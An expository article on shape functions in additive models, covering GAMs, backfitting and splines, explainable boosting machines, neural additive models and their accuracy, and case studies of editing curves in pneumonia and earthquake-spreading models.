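# Shape functions as explanations: from generalized additive models to neural additive models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

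## What is a shape function, and what does its plot guarantee?

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input. In a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the patient's age contributes one number, the heart rate another, and so on. The model adds these numbers to a constant and converts the total into a probability. Each input has a curve, called a shape function, that determines how much each value of that input contributes. Each curve fits on an ordinary graph, so a person who has looked at all the graphs has seen the whole model.

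GAMs come from statistics. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) replaced the straight lines in the regression models of the time with smooth curves, one per input. They did this mainly to solve an estimation problem, rather than for readability. Estimating an outcome without assuming a formula means averaging over similar cases, and with many inputs almost no two cases are similar in all of them. Estimating a separate curve for each input avoids this problem. Machine-learning researchers returned to GAMs in the 2010s largely because the curves can be graphed. They learned the curves with boosted decision trees, in what are now called explainable boosting machines, and later with small neural networks, in neural additive models. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a more recent design, also consist of plottable curves, but stack them in layers.

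### The additive equation

In symbols, a GAM is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where y is the outcome, E[y] its predicted mean, x₁ to xₚ the inputs, b₀ a constant and each fⱼ a shape function. The right-hand side is the score. If every fⱼ is a straight line, the equation reduces to ordinary linear or logistic regression.

The link function g is a fixed transformation that converts the predicted mean into the score. For a house price, g can leave the mean unchanged, so the score is the predicted price. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is a probability p, and the usual link is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Inverting this link gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Hastie and Tibshirani used it to model five-year survival in 306 breast cancer patients from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. The link keeps every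 predicted probability between 0 and 1, which a sum of curves used directly as the probability would not guarantee. On the log-odds scale, the general level of risk in a population also affects only the constant.

One can add any number to f₁ and subtract it from f₂ without changing a single prediction, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The convention is therefore to centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, with b₀ absorbing the offsets. A contribution above zero then raises the score relative to the average case, and one below zero lowers it. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Additive Models* that one can also set a whole curve to zero without biasing the predictions. This is strictly true only of the average score, because with a log-odds link the average probability can still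 shift a little.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) models death from pneumonia using 46 inputs for 14,199 patients. Its age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 for those 85 and older. The difference of 0.6 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8. (The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, some of them involving age, so a complete comparison would add those.) The heart-rate curve is flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, but this isn't evidence that risk is constant there, because the data contain no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had entered normal or unmeasured rates as 0. Agarwal and colleagues shade their graphs by the amount of data at each value, which would make such a gap visible.

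### The same step in score, a different step in probability

A model with three inputs scores an invented patient. The constant is −2, age contributes +0.9, respiration rate +0.6 and temperature −0.2. These add up to a score of −0.7, which converts to a probability of 0.33. If the respiration rate worsens and its contribution goes up by 0.5, the score becomes −0.2 and the probability 0.45, a rise of about twelve percentage points.

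Suppose a second patient has the same respiration rate but a total score of −4. The same deterioration raises the score to −3.5 and the probability from 0.018 to 0.029, about one percentage point. Both patients' odds grow by the same factor, e^0.5, or about 1.65. The respiration plot guarantees the change in score, but the change in probability also depends on the patient's other inputs. For small steps, it is roughly p(1 − p) times the change in score, where p is the patient's current probability, so it is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

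Even people who build such models find this hard. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan the coefficients of small logistic models with two inputs, and asked how far the output would move when one input changed. Among the 36 people whose answers they analysed, the most common answer was "don't know", wrong answers came next, and few answers were correct. The same people did much better when a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, replaced the logistic transformation; the gap in success rates was somewhere between 23 and 50 percentage points. The test was harder than normal practice because participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at, and the models had straight lines where a GAM has curves. A drawback of the straight-line version is that it turns every risk below about 7% into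 exactly 0, so the second patient above would have no risk before or after the deterioration.

With three or more classes, even the direction of a class's curve may not show whether that class becomes more or less likely. The model has one score per class, and the probability of a class depends on how its score compares with the others. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) gives a single-input toy model where the curve for class B rises while the probability of B falls, because the curve for class A rises faster.

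### Four properties of the plots

On the scale of the score, the additive equation gives a reader four things:

- Exactness. The plotted terms add up to the model's score for every input, with nothing left out. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly call their graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.
- Context independence. Changing one input from a to b changes the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Chang (2015), in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, has the one-line proof: subtract the score before the change from the score after it, and every other term cancels, leaving fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a).
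- As many plots as inputs. Ten inputs make ten graphs, and the graphs of a small model fit on one page.
- Editing. A person can redraw or delete one curve and leave all the others as they were.

None of these properties makes a particular curve easy to understand. A shape function learned without a fixed formula can wiggle and jump. *BAM* (2026) criticizes most modern GAMs for this and proposes compact formulas for the curves instead. The properties also don't automatically carry over to larger models. Interaction terms, which depend on two or more inputs, break context independence for those inputs, and stacked layers of curves raise harder problems.

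### What the plots leave open

All four properties describe the model. They don't guarantee that a curve matches the real relationship between an input and the outcome, and Zhang and colleagues complain that papers on additive models often treat claims about the model as claims about that relationship. Hastie and Tibshirani warned in 1986 that when inputs depend on each other, different sets of curves can produce the same fitted predictions, a problem later named concurvity. Chang observes that if two inputs act jointly, a GAM has no term for their joint effect, and the individual curves may absorb part of it in a misleading way.

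A curve can describe the data correctly without describing a cause. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. One of the systems tested, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to sending people home. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its other models, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because the networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

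Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern two decades later in their additive model, where it was confined to a single graph. They propose deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This is the best case for the editing property, but it also shows the limits of editing. Their model also predicts lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that early and aggressive care explains those graphs as well. Deleting the asthma graph doesn't correct the other two, so someone with medical knowledge has to examine each graph and identify the problem.

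### Transparent models or explained black boxes

Most machine-learning models have no such graphs, so their users often apply a separate explanation method after training. LIME (2016) fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs around one case. SHAP (2017) divides the prediction for one case among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the values could become known.

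Zhang and colleagues describe both methods as approximations of the model's behaviour, and Chang calls SHAP values secondary summaries. The first description is not quite right for SHAP, because the SHAP values for a case, if computed in full, add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction. But an input's SHAP value generally depends on the other inputs too. Suppose the score is x₁ times x₂, with independent inputs that each average zero. SHAP assigns each input half the product, so the value for x₁ changes with x₂ and cannot be drawn as a single curve. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out when such a curve exists. For a GAM without interaction terms, the common "interventional" form of SHAP returns the centred shape functions exactly, even if the inputs are correlated. For a nearest-neighbour classifier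 trained on income data, by contrast, their plot of SHAP values against age is a scattered cloud.

This fits the best-known argument for building transparent models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, so nobody would need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually cannot tell where. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may respond non-linearly to age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, so the linear model could have picked up race even if COMPAS never uses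 it. Rudin would rename such explanations "summaries of predictions". COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission.

The fidelity argument shows that an explanation errs, but not that it errs by much. Rudin's case for giving up black boxes therefore relies heavily on a second claim, that transparent models are usually almost as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors helped more than switching algorithms did. Later evidence mostly supports the claim. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*,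 reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets and found that neither method consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage shrank over time. The review covers only tabular data, so it has no bearing on images or text, for which Rudin's claim is more cautious.

Another objection is that the word "interpretable" has several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, including simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A GAM with five inputs does well by this standard, but one with five hundred fails, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be more simulatable than a sufficiently large linear model. A model is decomposable if every part has an intuitive meaning.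 GAMs are strongest here, provided the inputs themselves are meaningful. Even then, the meaning can be fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Rudin partly agrees with the objection, saying that no single definition can fit every domain. Lipton wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say first in which sense. Exactness and context independence at least meet that requirement, since one can check both against the equation.

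Lipton's remaining kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but one generally can't prove this for a deep network. A GAM may or may not be algorithmically transparent, because the additive equation doesn't specify how the curves are fitted.

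## How do splines and boosted trees learn shape functions?

To fit an additive model, a program has to recover several curves from data that record only their combined result. Statisticians in the 1980s did this with smoothers, which fit a curve through data points. Machine-learning researchers later used thousands of very small decision trees. Both methods produce a constant plus one curve per input. Splines, the most common smoothers, give smooth curves, while trees give curves that change in steps.

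### Backfitting

A shape function is easy to learn when there is only one input. Hastie and Tibshirani used a "running lines" smoother, which fits a straight line to the points nearest each data point and uses the line's height there as the height of the curve. The span is the share of the data that counts as near. A tiny span reproduces every data point, including the noise, and a huge one gives a single straight line. They chose the span by cross-validation, leaving out each case in turn and checking how well the others predicted it. They then took a wider span if it raised the error by less than 1%.

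The backfitting algorithm, which Friedman and Stuetzle published in 1981, applies this one-input tool to many inputs:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick an input. From each outcome, subtract the constant and the current values of all the other curves. The remainder, called the partial residual, is what this input's curve has to explain.
3. Smooth the partial residuals against the input, and shift the result so that it averages zero. It replaces the input's old curve.
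4. Do the same for the next input. After the last input, return to the first, and stop when the curves no longer change.

An invented data set of six fields shows why one round is not enough. The inputs are fertiliser and irrigation, each either yes or no. Two fields had neither and yielded 8 units each. One had only fertiliser and yielded 14, one had only irrigation and yielded 26, and two had both and yielded 32 each. Fertiliser therefore adds 6 units and irrigation adds 18. The average yield is 20. Because each input has only two values, smoothing here means averaging the residuals in each group.

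In round 1, the three unfertilised fields differ from the overall average by −12, −12 and +6. These differences average −6, so the fertiliser curve is −6 for those fields. It is +6 for the fertilised fields. The gap of 12 is twice the true effect, because two of the three fertilised fields were also irrigated. After subtracting this curve, the residuals average −8 on the dry fields and +8 on the irrigated ones, and these averages become the irrigation curve. In round 2, the fertiliser curve is refitted after subtracting the irrigation curve, which gives −3.33 and +3.33. The irrigation curve then becomes −8.89 for the dry fields and +8.89 for the irrigated ones.

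| | Fertiliser curve | Irrigation curve |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | ±6 | ±8 |
| After round 2 | ±3.33 | ±8.89 |
| Final | ±3 | ±9 |

Each round divides the remaining error by nine. If irrigation and fertiliser had been unrelated across the fields, a single round would have given the final answer.

Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, found the same effect in 330 measurements of ozone. When they smoothed ozone against only the height of the base of a temperature inversion, the curve was quite different from the one for height in an additive model that also included temperature. They suggest that height, which is negatively correlated with temperature, acts as a substitute for it when temperature is missing from the model. They also proved that backfitting always converges to a solution for a class of smoothers that includes the common splines,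 although the solution may not be unique if the inputs depend on each other.

Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because curves on the log-odds scale can't be subtracted from outcomes of 0 and 1. Hastie and Tibshirani's "local scoring" procedure gives each case a working outcome, equal to its current predicted log-odds plus (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where y is the actual outcome and p is the current predicted probability. A patient with p = 0.5 who survives (y = 1) has log-odds of 0 and a working outcome of 0 + 0.5/0.25 = 2. The program runs backfitting on the working outcomes, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then recomputes the probabilities and repeats. On the breast cancer data, the resulting curves explained 13% of the deviance, a measure of misfit, compared with 7% for straight lines. A formula that other statisticians had designed by hand for the same patients explained 15%. It included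 a product of age and year of operation, which no sum of one-input curves can reproduce.

### Splines and the roughness penalty

A spline consists of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that meet at points called knots. At each knot, the height, slope and curvature of the two pieces match. One can write a spline as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are fixed bump-shaped functions spaced along the input's axis:

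f(x) = c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + … + c_K B_K(x)

A cubic bump is nonzero only across four neighbouring gaps between knots, so changing its weight c changes the curve only there. The bumps stay fixed during fitting and only the weights change, so fitting is an ordinary linear regression with the bumps as predictors. With a moderate number of bumps, one can solve for the curves of all the model's inputs at once, without backfitting.

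With few knots the curve cannot follow the data, and with many it follows the noise. Buja and colleagues disliked having to choose both the number of knots and their positions, and preferred the smoothing spline, which has a knot at every distinct data value and controls the wiggles with a penalty. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The sum is the misfit to the data. The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so the integral is zero for a straight line and large for a wiggly curve. The number λ sets how heavily bending is penalized relative to misfit. At λ = 0 the curve can pass through every point, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the least-squares straight line. Changing λ can therefore make the plot of the same data wavy or nearly straight. Software usually chooses λ by a form of cross-validation, which optimizes prediction rather than the readability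 of the plot.

The penalty rises steeply with fine detail. Doubling the frequency of a wave while keeping its height the same multiplies the penalty by 16. Fitting a rise of a given height into half the distance multiplies it by eight, and a vertical jump would make it infinite. A smoothing spline therefore always turns a jump in the data into a slope.

The balance also varies along the curve. The misfit dominates where data points are dense, so the curve follows them, while the penalty dominates where they are sparse and makes the curve nearly straight. A spline can therefore continue a steep slope into a region with hardly any data.

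### Cyclic boosting

A decision tree with one input cuts the number line into a few intervals and predicts a single value in each. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) built shape functions out of such trees by gradient boosting, which assembles a model from many small corrections. All curves start at zero. The program computes the residuals of the current model, fits a small tree to them using only the first input, and adds the tree to that input's curve. It then recomputes the residuals, does the same for the second input, and keeps cycling through the inputs. Backfitting has the same pseudocode except for one line, which replaces an input's old curve with the new fit instead of adding the fit to it.

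The explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of the open-source library InterpretML (2019), also shrinks each tree before adding it. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) uses the default settings. Each tree has at most three leaves (intervals), and the model adds only 1% of each tree's prediction. Training runs for up to 5,000 rounds and stops early if predictions on held-out data have not improved for 50 rounds.

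With a small learning rate, the order of the inputs hardly matters. On the six fields, the first fertiliser tree still fits ±6, but the model adds only ±0.06, and irrigation then gets about ±0.1. Starting with irrigation would change these numbers by less than 1%. In the first round of backfitting, by contrast, fertiliser gets ±6 if it is fitted first and ±2.67 if irrigation is. But boosting needs about 500 rounds to reach ±3.1 for fertiliser and ±8.9 for irrigation, which is close to what backfitting reached after two.

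Trees that all use the same single input add up to one step function, so their sum can be read even when there are thousands of them. It would be unreadable if each tree used several inputs. Suppose one tree for age contributes −0.2 below 67 and +0.3 from 67 up, and another contributes −0.1 below 50 and +0.1 from 50 up. Their sum is −0.3 below 50, −0.1 from 50 to 66, and +0.4 from 67 up. More trees for age would only add steps or change their values. The finished EBM consists of one lookup table per input, which stores these values centred to average zero, and the trees can be discarded. If the modeller wants pair terms, the program learns them afterwards, from the residuals of the single-input curves.

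Boosting can fit noise, so the method also uses bagging, which trains on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. The average of several lookup tables is also a lookup table, and the error bars on published EBM plots show the spread between them.

Lou and colleagues compared the methods on eleven real data sets and one artificial one. The table gives the average error on the real ones, relative to splines, and the results for three of them. The concrete task is to predict the compressive strength of concrete, and the letter task is to tell letters in the first half of the alphabet from those in the second.

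| Model | Average error (splines = 1) | Concrete, root mean squared error | Letters, % wrong | Music, root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.45 | 10.43 | 27.5 | 9.61 |
| Additive model with splines | 1.00 | 5.67 | 17.5 | 9.27 |
| Additive model with boosted, bagged trees | 0.95 | 4.89 | 17.2 | 9.42 |
| Random forest, which can combine inputs | 0.84 | 4.98 | 6.2 | 9.70 |

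Most of the gain comes from replacing straight lines with curves of any kind. Trees improve on splines by about 5% on average, but they do worse on the music data. Both perform much worse than the random forest on the letter data, because recognising a letter depends on combinations of inputs.

Trees also need to be small to keep their advantage. On a data set about the state of a computer system, boosted trees with two leaves and no bagging had an error of 2.68, slightly lower than the 2.81 for splines. With sixteen leaves, the error was 7.07. Using trees inside backfitting worked about as well for numerical outcomes, but it was slow because each round discards the previous curves. On yes-or-no outcomes, some runs diverged or never finished.

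### Why tree curves jump

A tree can represent a jump with a single split, placed wherever it reduces the error most. If later trees keep splitting near the same place, the jump remains in the sum. Lou and colleagues argue that many real relationships have jumps. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and people who grant loans, admit students or order medical procedures often use fixed thresholds. Their spline and tree plots agree in broad outline, but the tree plots show details that are faint or absent in the spline plots, and the tree models were more accurate on the plotted data sets.

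Spline and tree curves also differ at their ends. In a spam filter trained on word frequencies, several of the spline curves rise or fall steeply at the right-hand edge, where there are few emails. The tree curves are less extreme there because a tree predicts a constant value beyond its last split.

But noise can also produce a step. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The error bars around 67 are fairly tight, and the researchers suggest that retirement at about 65 may have changed patients' activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. They say the jump at 86 could be an artefact, or doctors could be treating patients over 85 differently. The curve also drops above age 100, which they attribute to mild overfitting because the data contain very few patients that old. A spline model of the same patients shows a smooth rise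 with age and none of these details, real or not. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, repairs the drop by forcing the curve never to fall there, and suspects that human habits or policies cause almost every jump at a round number.

### The pneumonia model and its asthma curve

Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Almost 11% of the patients died. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression reached 0.843, a random forest 0.846, a boosted-tree model called LogitBoost 0.849, the additive model 0.854, and the additive model with ten pair terms 0.858. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so these differences are too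 small to rank the methods reliably, but restricting the model to readable curves did not visibly reduce accuracy on this problem.

The shapes of the curves mattered more than the pair terms. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous input by hand into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues trained the model with pair terms on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, erasing most of its lead over logistic regression.

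Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its graph has only two levels, and the level for asthmatic patients is below zero. Anyone with medical training can see that this is odd. It happens because the data don't record how fast or how intensively doctors treated a patient, so the asthma graph includes the benefit of the intensive care that asthmatic patients usually got.

Whether this makes the graph wrong depends on how it is used. Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to know how patients will fare under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to admit cannot rely on it, because that decision changes the care patients get.

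Editing the asthma graph only partly corrects the model. Setting the graph to zero stops the model from lowering the predicted risk for asthmatic patients, but they then get the same prediction as otherwise identical patients without asthma, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. A positive value would be closer to the truth, but the data contain too few untreated asthmatic patients to estimate it, so a doctor has to supply the number. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be worse than editing the graph. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input changes the curves of the inputs correlated with it, so the curve for wheezing, for example, could take over part of the asthma effect.

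An ordinary test could not confirm the repair either. The asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that correctly predicted their high risk without that care would score worse on them. Checking the repair would require data from patients whose treatment did not depend on their asthma, and giving patients worse care to collect such data would be unethical.

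### What editing costs in accuracy

Hsiao and colleagues measured this loss for an EBM that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground when an earthquake makes wet soil lose its strength. Their data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake, including 3,055 where the ground moved by more than 0.3 metres. The model has five inputs: groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (the strength of the shaking), elevation, distance to the nearest river, and slope. With all ten possible pair terms, it classified 80% of the test sites correctly, compared with 82% for a random forest and 84% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that can combine many inputs.

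Several of its curves contradict soil physics. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the curve is negative where groundwater is less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground spread at 2 of them. The pair term for groundwater and shaking is also negative where the water is shallow and the shaking strong, and the ground spread at only 2 of the 35 sites in that region. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, protected these sites.

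They corrected the curves for groundwater, shaking and river distance by hand. For groundwater and shaking, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the parts of the original that agree with physics, then replaced the original with it. For river distance, they drew a single step, because a riverbank gives the ground somewhere to move and that effect should vanish quickly with distance. Each pair term is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and they replaced the cells that differed most from a grid built by adding the two corrected curves. For the groundwater and shaking pair, this changed about 12% of the cells.

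Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading at sites where none had occurred. One of these sites is 90 metres from a river and had strong shaking, but did not spread. The original model classified it correctly because the pair term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7. The edit changed that contribution to +3.2, which made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model even here, because its term agrees with physics and the original model was right for a wrong reason.

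That preference is reasonable if the model is meant for other places, where the unknown protective factor may be absent. But the study tests both models only on sites from the same earthquake, so it can show how much the edits reduce performance there but not whether they help elsewhere. Part of the reduction may come from how the edits were made. The replacement cells in the pair terms repeat effects that the single-input curves already contain, so the model counts them twice. The edits also left out the term with the largest average effect in the original model, which combines elevation and shaking, because no one knows what shape it should have.

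Experts can also choose which terms a model uses before the final training run. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to imitate a neural-network controller that adjusts a Belgian wind farm's output to help balance the grid. One curve raised the output target whenever the farm had already delivered more than scheduled. Because this could make the controller follow a forecast error regardless of what the grid needed, they replaced the curve with a pair term that includes the forecast error, chose the other terms on similar grounds, and trained the model again. In a simulation with real data, the full EBM cut the cost of imbalances by 89% compared with no control, and the version that experts could justify cut it by 80%. Giving more weight to financially important decisions during training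 raised the second figure to 82%.

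## What changes when each shape function is a neural network?

A neural additive model (NAM) uses the same equation as any other GAM, but computes each shape function with a small neural network. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the design and found NAMs about as accurate as EBMs in their tests. NAMs differ in practice because their training lets modellers share curves between related tasks or build an additive model into a larger system.

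### One network per input

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. An ordinary unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This cut-off at zero is called ReLU, and without it the network could produce only a straight line, however many layers it had. In a NAM, each input has its own subnetwork. One of the two versions that Agarwal and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, for a total of 6,401 adjustable numbers per input.

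Gradient descent trains all the subnetworks at once, whereas backfitting and cyclic boosting update one curve at a time. For each batch of 1,024 cases, the program adds up the subnetworks' outputs for each case and compares the predictions with the outcomes. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error signal for each subnetwork is p − y, the predicted probability minus the outcome. If a patient with p = 0.33 dies (y = 1), every subnetwork gets the signal −0.67 and raises its curve at that patient's value.

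Using a neural network for each shape function is an idea that predates deep learning. William Potts proposed "generalized additive neural networks" in 1999, but they typically had one hidden unit per input, and a person had to inspect plots before adding another.

### Units that can jump

Agarwal and colleagues wanted curves that can jump, like those of boosted trees. MIMIC-II, a data set about deaths in intensive care, includes a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most patients never had this measurement, and the data set gives them the average value, 332. These patients were mostly healthier, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The spline that Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) fitted to the same data in *NODE-GAM* showed only a broad dip between about 300 and 600.

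Ordinary networks also tend to smooth over jumps. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no outcomes for each value. The correct curve is a random zigzag. A network with 1,024 ReLU units still gave a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. Their remedy was the exp-centred (ExU) unit:

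h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here w and b are learned, and f is usually ReLU with an upper limit of 1. The output is 0 until x reaches b, rises in a straight line to 1, and then stays there. At w = 4 the slope is about 55, so the whole rise takes up less than 1% of the range from −1 to 1, and the ExU unit comes close to a single split in a decision tree. Increasing w to 5 makes the slope 148. In an ordinary unit the weight is itself the slope, so training would have to move the weight from 55 to 148 to get the same change.

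With these units, the network followed the zigzag much more closely. But the zigzag test rewards overfitting, and on real data the same flexibility lets the network fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the prediction error. One grows with the squared output of each subnetwork, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support it. The other grows with the squared weights. They also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, and feature dropout, which switches off whole subnetworks so that correlated inputs share an effect. Automatic tuning chose a dropout rate of 80% for credit card fraud data but used feature dropout on only one of five data sets.

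The final model averages 20 NAMs, each trained on a different random part of the data. Averaging still gives one curve per input, as it does with bagged trees. The published plots also show the individual curves as faint lines, so a reader can see where they diverge.

### Accuracy in the original tests

The table shows results for four data sets. Higher AUC and lower root mean squared error are better. The fraud data contain 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The unrestricted network has ten hidden layers of 100 units.

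| Model | Intensive care deaths, AUC | Card fraud, AUC | California house prices, error | FICO credit scores, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.34 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.49 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.51 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.35 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.32 |

The differences between NAMs and EBMs are all smaller than the variation between test rounds. The unrestricted network has a clear advantage only on house prices, where its error is about 12% lower than the NAM's. This is likely because the effect of location on price depends on latitude and longitude jointly, and a NAM has a separate curve for each.

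ExU units have not proved very useful. Even in the original study, tuning selected ReLU units on three of five data sets. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths among 14,960 intensive care patients from a newer database, MIMIC-III. A NAM with ExU units had an AUC of 0.776, while two versions with ReLU units had AUCs of 0.789 and 0.790. Zhang, Martinelli and John cite this work in saying that ReLU appears to do better in practice. Chang and colleagues think the two are probably about equal, and on the fraud data ExU units did better (0.980 against 0.974). ReLU is therefore the sensible default, but Bouchiat and colleagues found that ensembles of ReLU networks tend to produce nearly identical curves, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty.

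### What gradient training makes possible

Gradient descent can train several connected models as one. Suppose two related outcomes depend on the same inputs. A multitask NAM gives each input several subnetworks, h₁, h₂ and so on, and each task learns its own weights for combining them:

f(x) = u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) for one task, and f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) for the other

Each task still has one curve per input, so a reader can ignore the subnetworks that produce it. Agarwal and colleagues tested sharing on six artificial tasks that had two of their three curves in common, with 2,500 training cases. Sharing reduced the mean squared error by 34% on average.

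In the example with real data, a multitask NAM uses ProPublica's data on defendants in Florida to predict reoffending by men and by women as separate tasks. The gain in AUC was negligible, from 0.716 to 0.723 for women and from 0.735 to 0.737 for men, well within the variation between test rounds. The curves were more informative. A NAM trained on everyone assigned higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian ones. The multitask curve for men, who make up 81% of the data, looked similar. The curve for women assigned Black women lower risk than Black men, but white and Hispanic women higher risk than men of the same group. Whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour also mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

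The same change in an input can move this model's score by different amounts for men and women, so the model has context independence only within each sex. In effect, it contains an interaction between sex and every other input, shown as two sets of plots.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a NAM as one component of a larger model, using data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients. The NAM takes a patient's characteristics and outputs the estimated benefit of each treatment. A second model uses these benefits to predict the risk of death. No one can observe a patient's benefit directly, so training adjusts the NAM's curves by passing the error in the predicted deaths back through the second model. According to the curves, anticoagulants help less as a blood marker of inflammation rises, while glucocorticoids help slightly more. If doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the data,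 the curves also reflect those choices.

Boosted trees don't fit into such a system because moving a split point slightly usually changes no prediction, so there is no gradient to follow. But Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023), in *Structural Neural Additive Models*, train splines by gradient descent, including the knot positions, with only a few hundred parameters. Agarwal and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that NAMs are the only non-linear GAMs suited to this use.

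### The successors

In a NAM, the number of parameters grows by about 6,400 with each input. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replace the separate subnetworks with a single network that has one input and 100 outputs. The outputs are basis functions h₁ to h₁₀₀, and each shape function is a weighted sum of them:

fⱼ(xⱼ) = aⱼ₁h₁(xⱼ) + aⱼ₂h₂(xⱼ) + … + aⱼ₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xⱼ)

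This looks like the formula for a spline, except that the model learns the basis functions and uses the same ones for every input. Each additional input adds about 100 parameters, but the shared network has 62,820, so the design has fewer parameters than a NAM only when there are ten or more inputs. Its curves are also more stable: when Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the California data from different random starts, the NAM's curves varied five times as much, mainly where data were sparse.

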